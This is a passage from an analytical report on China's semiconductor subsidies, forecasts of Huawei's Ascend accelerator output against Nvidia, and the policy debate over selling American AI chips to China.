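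Local governments' choices may be part of the reason. *Growth, development, and structural change at the firm-level* (2020) cites evidence that poorer regions that offer subsidies can attract unproductive companies. A productive company loses more by moving away from its suppliers and universities, so it needs a larger subsidy to relocate. Research reviewed in *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021) also provides little evidence that state programmes for small technology companies increased innovation.

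These studies could miss progress in chipmaking. Researchers usually measure a company's output by its revenue. If a foundry makes 10% more chips with the same workers and machines but cuts its prices by 10%, its revenue falls by 1% (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99), so the foundry can look slightly less productive. A new chip factory also uses workers and machines for years before its yields are good. Samples of listed companies up to 2018 exclude Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, which are among the most important recipients.

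Convincing studies of the Big Fund are scarce, partly because it has invested in most of China's large chip companies. The few it hasn't funded are usually smaller or different in other ways, so they make a poor comparison. If, for example, funded companies grow by 30% and the others by 10%, the fund may have caused the difference or may have invested in the companies with the best prospects.

### Failed projects and corruption

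The best-known failure is Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor, or HSMC. It began in 2017 with support from a district government in Wuhan and planned to spend 128 billion yuan (nearly $20 billion) on an advanced foundry. Its founders had no record in chipmaking, but they hired a former head of research at TSMC as chief executive. HSMC bought a lithography machine from ASML and soon used it as collateral for a bank loan. The money ran out in 2020, the district took over, and in 2021 the company dismissed its staff without having produced a chip.

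In January 2022 the Wall Street Journal counted at least six large Chinese chip projects that had failed in three years, after spending at least $2.3 billion. That is under 2% of the $142 billion that the industry estimates China has provided in support. Abandoned factories are therefore probably a small part of the waste. Factories that subsidies keep open while they make chips worth less than the cost of production could easily waste more, and they are much harder to count.

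In 2022 Chinese anti-corruption investigators detained the Big Fund's president, Ding Wenwu, and several people from the company that managed its money. They also detained Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, which the OECD had found received more than $3 billion in cheap loans. In 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence after finding that he had taken state assets worth 470 million yuan and caused another 890 million yuan of losses, about $190 million in all.

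The sums stolen were small relative to the amounts Unigroup borrowed. The group spent heavily on acquisitions, defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and needed a rescue by state-backed investors. Yet it built up YMTC, which became one of the world's most advanced makers of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. In 2021 Unigroup would have looked like a failure if judged by its finances, but perhaps not if judged by YMTC's technology.

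Hefei is the usual example of local investment that worked. According to *Why China Succeeds* (2026), the city rescued the display maker BOE with 17.5 billion yuan and later helped to found CXMT, taking a majority stake. Some of its other investments lost money, but the successful ones brought very large returns. It is hard to tell how much of this was skill. When dozens of cities bet on new industries, a few will do very well even if all of them choose badly, and those few become the case studies.

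### Has China's chip policy worked?

Scott Kennedy calls China's results in leading-edge chipmaking a "disruptive failure" in *The Power of Innovation* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the evidence, SMIC is the world's third-largest foundry but has only about 6% of production, and analysts put it two or three generations behind TSMC. Its yields are low, and it can't buy EUV machines. Kennedy thinks the gap may widen, and he agrees with the analyst Jimmy Goodrich that China will probably remain a "fast-follower".

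He also points to research budgets, which are 17.7% of sales at American chip companies and 9.2% at Chinese ones. For every $100 of chips sold worldwide, American companies sell about $50 and spend $8.85 on research, while Chinese companies sell $4.50 and spend $0.41. By this measure, American companies spend more than 20 times as much on research. The true gap is smaller, because Huawei designs its chips inside a much larger business and the Chinese state funds laboratories directly, but it is probably still very wide.

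Writing for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) ten months before Kennedy, Ho judges the policy by a wider set of products. China had caught up in flash memory, was catching up in DRAM and had a large share of mature chips. Ho also argues that some of the apparent waste was useful. Chinese governments subsidise every stage, from design software and tools to the cars and servers that use the chips. Buyers can choose among several suppliers, which compete hard on price, and subsidised demand for the final products gives chipmakers the volume they need to learn. An article in American Affairs (2026) goes further, describing an era of Chinese ascendancy in chip manufacturing.

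These accounts disagree more about which chips matter than about the facts. Kennedy is right that the policy hasn't produced a foundry to match TSMC, and for accelerators this is the most important test. Under Made in China 2025, Beijing also aimed for Chinese production to meet 70% of the country's chip demand by 2025. The research firm IC Insights put the figure at about 17% in 2021, including chips that foreign companies made in China, so Beijing almost certainly missed its target by a long way.

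But events since March 2026 favour Ho on memory. The 4.5% market share that Kennedy cites would have been about $36 billion of the roughly $790 billion of chips sold worldwide in 2025. CXMT alone sold about $18 billion of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026. Most of that came from higher prices during the shortage, and the same chips would have sold for only about $4 billion at the previous year's prices. However, CXMT's share of DRAM sales also nearly doubled, even though its rivals benefited from the high prices too. It now has the profits to pay for its own attempt at HBM, the memory used in AI accelerators.

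The policy was worth its cost only if the gains to Chinese companies and their customers exceed what the money could have achieved elsewhere. A large market share or an advanced chip would not prove that they do. Nobody has published a calculation for chips like the one for shipbuilding, which put shipbuilders' return at 18% of the subsidy.

### What China would have built without the subsidies

State money probably made the most difference in memory chips, where few private investors would have covered CXMT's early losses while it competed with three much larger companies. It probably made less difference in mature chips, because China is the world's largest chip market and private and foreign companies would have built some factories there anyway. Competition between local governments also makes it harder to count the factories that subsidies added, since a factory that Shenzhen pays to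 attract might otherwise have gone to Shanghai.

US export controls make the effect of China's subsidies even harder to isolate. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls clearly accelerated Beijing's push for self-reliance. Subsidies and controls also strengthen each other, since a subsidy to Chinese toolmakers achieves more when Chinese factories cannot freely buy the best American machines. Suppose a Chinese toolmaker would sell 10 machines a year with neither policy, 15 with subsidies alone, 13 with controls alone and 25 with both. Subsidies add 5 machines without controls, but 12 with them. Any estimate of how much of the toolmaker's growth came from subsidies therefore depends on what it assumes about US controls.

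## Forecasts of Chinese chip supply and the dispute over selling to China

Epoch AI estimated in September that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, with less than 4% of the combined computing power of the chips Nvidia makes that year. This gap matters for American policy because the effect of selling accelerators to China depends on how soon Chinese companies could make enough of their own.

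### How analysts forecast output

A forecaster works out how many accelerators the available silicon would allow, then how many the available memory would allow:

chips from silicon = wafers × dies per wafer × yield / dies per chip

chips from memory = HBM stacks / stacks per chip

AI chip output is limited by the supply of logic dies or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whichever is enough for fewer chips, and some of those chips fail during packaging. If SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 910C, with room for 80 dies on each wafer and 30% of them working, it would make 5.8 million good dies a year, enough for 2.9 million chips. But each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for only 250,000 chips, even if SMIC used more wafers or improved its yields.

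Stockpiles delayed the effect of this limit. Chinese companies obtained about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 7 million of those stacks in the month between Washington's announcement of HBM controls and the compliance deadline.

SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have spare capacity in 2026, when it would be able to make 60,000 advanced wafers a month. But Huawei executive Yu Chengdong said that China's advanced factories can't meet demand for both phone chips and AI chips, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

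### Epoch AI's forecast to 2031

Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate from each source of memory. The last column below shows Epoch AI's chip counts multiplied by each chip's rated speed. The total is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Cheaper memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
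| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI infers them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung chips.

The stockpile should run out in 2026, so for later years Epoch AI asks what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It assumes that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, and that Huawei will get 75% of the output at first and 65% later. The gap with Nvidia then has two parts:

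compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Huawei's output could therefore still be about 1% of Nvidia's even if CXMT fixed most of the memory shortage. By 2028 the larger problem would be the processors. SMIC's transistors are about half as dense as TSMC's, and its next process raises density by only about 20%, so Huawei has to get most of its planned gains by putting more silicon in each package. Huawei does better in memory bandwidth, where Nvidia's lead shrinks from 71 times to 32 times.

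The ninefold lead depends heavily on one unreleased Nvidia chip, the Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI assumes the chip will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but early reports said a terabyte. With a terabyte and the same speed, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte would fall to about 2.3 times, and the total gap would be about 25 times. Nvidia is reportedly cutting the chip's memory because HBM is scarce, so Epoch AI's assumption is more plausible.

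The forecast for CXMT is at least as uncertain. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. CXMT has reportedly begun trial production of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, and could mass-produce it in 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*). If CXMT's expansion runs a year late, Nvidia's lead in usable HBM in 2028 would be about 20-fold instead of 11-fold.

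TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei is also designing its own HBM, with twice the data-pin density of the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce. A better design would improve each chip, but Huawei would still need a factory to make the memory in volume.

Smuggling wouldn't close the gap either. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for 2030, with Chinese factories devoting 600,000 wafers a month to HBM, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

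After that, Huawei is counting on LogicFolding, its technique for stacking one layer of processor circuits on another. It aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 using much older machines. US export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding the layers, so Washington has less power to slow this work.

Yield is a bigger obstacle, because a stack works only if both layers do. If 70% of small phone dies work, about half of two-layer stacks will work (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). With 800-square-millimetre dies at the same defect rate, barely 1% of stacks would work, unless Huawei tested the dies before bonding them. Huawei is starting with phones and plans its first stacked Ascend chip for 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to ship stacked chips made on a much newer process.

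### Why the forecasts differ

In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a forecast with a median case and a high case, the latter of which he considered very aggressive.

| | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | McGuire, December 2025 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascends in 2025 | 805,000 | 400,000 (high case 800,000) | 800,000 |
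| Ascends in 2026 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM alone | 1 million (high case 2 million) | 1.5 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | Not estimated | under 3% (high case 4%) | under 4% |

The main disagreement is over memory. McGuire didn't model it and assumed that output would keep growing. SemiAnalysis treated high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a hard limit and dismissed cheaper memory as unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM can support 240,000 chips. Its total is higher because it also counts 750,000 chips with cheaper memory, which account for about 60% of the difference, and chips with foreign HBM, which account for the rest.

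These differences matter a lot to a Chinese company waiting for chips, but they barely change the comparison with Nvidia. Even in McGuire's high case, which has twice as many Ascends as his median case, Huawei's share stays below 5% in 2026.

### How earlier forecasts and targets turned out

American forecasts for 2025 were too low. In June of that year, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips, but IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei cards sold, close to McGuire's high case. SemiAnalysis's forecast was almost exactly right. McGuire says it forecast only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, apparently mistaking its estimate of how many chips Chinese HBM could support in 2026 for its 2025 forecast.

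Even an accurate count of Ascend chips can overstate what China can make without foreign parts. Many of the 2025 chips contained TSMC dies, and most of their HBM came from South Korea, so the Commerce Department's number may have been a better guide to China's own capacity.

SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. This looks roughly right for chips with HBM, which Epoch AI estimates at 750,000, but SemiAnalysis underestimated Huawei's willingness to sell chips without it.

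McGuire also thought China was unlikely to spare scarce chips for customers abroad. On 30 November 2026 Huawei began renting Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The scale isn't known but is probably small, since the shortage at home had led Huawei to put off selling the chips abroad in September.

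Beijing's own targets have erred in the other direction. Made in China 2025 called for China to supply 40% of its core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025, and analysts have widely applied these targets to chips.

| Year | Target | Estimated share of China's chip demand made in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 40% | about 16% |
| 2021 | None | about 17% |
| 2025 | 70% | about 20%, if the 2022 forecast was right |

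The estimates come from IC Insights, which forecast in 2022 that the share would reach 21% in 2026. Excluding foreign-owned factories in China, the share was about 6% in 2020. Growth in memory and mature chips may have pushed the 2025 share above the forecast, but to reach 70%, it would have had to quadruple in four years.

The subsidies may have had some effect even though China missed its 70% target, because officials may set targets to mobilise local governments rather than to predict output. But American policymakers who assume Beijing will meet its targets are likely to overestimate Chinese supply, while relying on Washington's figure for 2025 would have led them to underestimate it.

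### The arguments for and against selling

Opponents of selling AI chips to China argue that the sales relieve a shortage China can't soon fix with subsidies. McGuire calculated that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same computing speed as an H100, so by Epoch AI's numbers, 3 million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

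SemiAnalysis argues that selling chips to China would give it a buffer without slowing its drive for self-sufficiency, which began before the export controls. It says Washington should approve a better chip only once Chinese companies can ship a competitive one in volume.

Supporters of selling to China argue that a Chinese company that buys from Nvidia doesn't buy from Huawei, which loses both revenue and customers who would find faults in its chips and software. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese competitors. In July 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim of selling to China was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Nvidia warned investors in its quarterly report of August 2026 that its exclusion from Chinese data centres was helping competitors win customers and developers,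 according to Huxiu.

Neither side usually states its predictions precisely, but the arguments imply different results if large American sales resume.

| | Opponents of sales | Supporters of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of Chinese accelerators | Fall as the shortage eases | Fall far enough to hurt Chinese makers |
| Orders for Chinese accelerators | Change little, because makers already sell out | Fall |
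| Chinese investment | Continues, because Beijing wants self-sufficiency | Slows |

Both could be partly right. Suppose Huawei makes 900,000 units of compute and sells each for $50,000. If Nvidia supplies another million units and the price falls to $40,000, Huawei takes in $9 billion less, but it still sells everything it makes, so it keeps its customers and continues to learn from them. Huawei would start losing orders only if Nvidia supplied enough to end the shortage.

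### What happened in 2026

The H200 episode was a small test of selling to China. About 50,000 of the chips entered the country, according to an estimate based on Nvidia's accounts, equal to only about 6% of Huawei's output for the year. The 600,000 held in Hong Kong would have been equal to about two-thirds of that output.

With so few American chips arriving, Chinese chip prices rose. By September Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT, up 20% to 50% in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). That is almost double the $20,000 Epoch AI assumed, so Huawei's compute costs more relative to Nvidia's than in Epoch AI's comparison.

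Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM, but Huawei was probably also charging more because it could. The price of a 950DT, which has 144 gigabytes of memory, rose by $6,200 to $12,400. For HBM to explain all of that, it would have to have risen by roughly $43 to $86 a gigabyte in two months. The price of the 950PR, which probably has no HBM, also rose from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000 during the year, as 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%* reports. The 950PR's memory has become more expensive too, which probably explains part of that increase.

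Buyers wanted Nvidia's chips even more. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Rental prices for older Nvidia chips had also risen elsewhere, so China's restrictions don't explain the whole increase.

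These prices fit the opponents' account of a severe shortage. They also fit the supporters' claim that keeping Nvidia out raises Chinese makers' revenue.

The evidence on orders favours opponents of selling to China, at least for small sales. ByteDance received about 10,000 H200s in the summer, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), but it didn't cut back on Chinese chips. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese designer, doubled its planned deliveries to ByteDance that year from 50,000 to 100,000, partly by giving up chips it had meant to use itself.

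The effect of Nvidia's sales on Chinese investment is harder to test over a few months, but Nvidia's record sales in China in 2024 didn't stop Huawei from investing. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment that year, 27% more than the year before, according to SemiAnalysis. Fear of losing access to Nvidia's chips may even have encouraged that spending, and the fear would remain if Washington allowed sales again.

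The best evidence for supporters of chip sales to China concerns software. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia's chips had not been available, DeepSeek would have had to keep working on the problem. By autumn 2026, DeepSeek had released tools that let programmers use the same Python code on Nvidia and Huawei chips. These tools make it easier for other companies to switch to Huawei, and Huawei would keep that benefit even if American sales resumed.

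### Beijing's limits on purchases

Before the H200 opening took effect, McGuire called China's refusal of weaker Nvidia chips "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better ones. Washington then approved the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20, and Beijing still kept most H200s out. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but a year of expensive compute is a lot to accept for a stronger bargaining position. A wish to protect Chinese chipmakers explains the restrictions better.

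Beijing's requests also fit this explanation. In the 2025 trade talks, according to SemiAnalysis, it asked Washington to relax controls on HBM, which would let Huawei make more chips. When Beijing allowed some H200s in, it wanted companies to use them for training and to prefer Chinese chips for running finished models. This eases the shortage in training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and preserves demand for them in running models, where they are more competitive.

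Beijing's control over imports weakens the argument that selling American chips to China would hold Huawei back. If Washington allows sales, Beijing can admit enough chips to help Chinese AI companies but too few to take many orders from Huawei. Supporters of sales can reply that Beijing's control is imperfect, because buyers also get chips through intermediaries. Nvidia would still earn money from the chips Beijing admitted, and the US Treasury would collect its tariff.

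A better test may come in 2027 with the RTX PRO 5500, a weaker Nvidia chip that needs no US licence. Chinese companies have ordered more than 6 million of the cards at about $11,400 each, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia can make at most 3 million that year for all customers worldwide, and has told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they asked for. The orders probably exaggerate demand, since buyers who expect to receive only a small share of their order have a reason to ask for more than they need.

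권 (2026) reports in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* that buyers mainly want the Nvidia card for running models, the work Beijing hopes to reserve for Chinese chips. At current prices, it costs about the same as Huawei's 950PR. If Nvidia fills 5% to 10% of the orders, 300,000 to 600,000 cards could reach China, compared with the 750,000 units of the 950PR that Huawei planned for 2026. If Beijing lets the Nvidia cards in and Huawei still sells every 950PR without cutting its price, the claim that American sales take customers from Chinese makers will look much weaker.
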